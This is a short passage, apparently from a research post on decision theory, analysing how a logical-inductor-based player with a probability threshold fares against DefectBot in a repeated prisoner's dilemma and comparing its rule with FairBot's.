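So P_n(F_n) tends to t. If the proportion of rounds in which the player cooperates converges, it also converges to t. With t = 0.9, DefectBot exploits the player in about 90% of rounds and earns 2.8 on average. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases both figures. When the same rule uses proofs instead of probabilities, it is equivalent to FairBot's, as *Is there only one FairBot?* explains, and FairBot never cooperates with DefectBot.

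A player could also require the price of O_n itself to be above t. It would then cooperate with DefectBot in only finitely many rounds. But two such players can both defect forever at prices near 0, as two inductor FairBots can.
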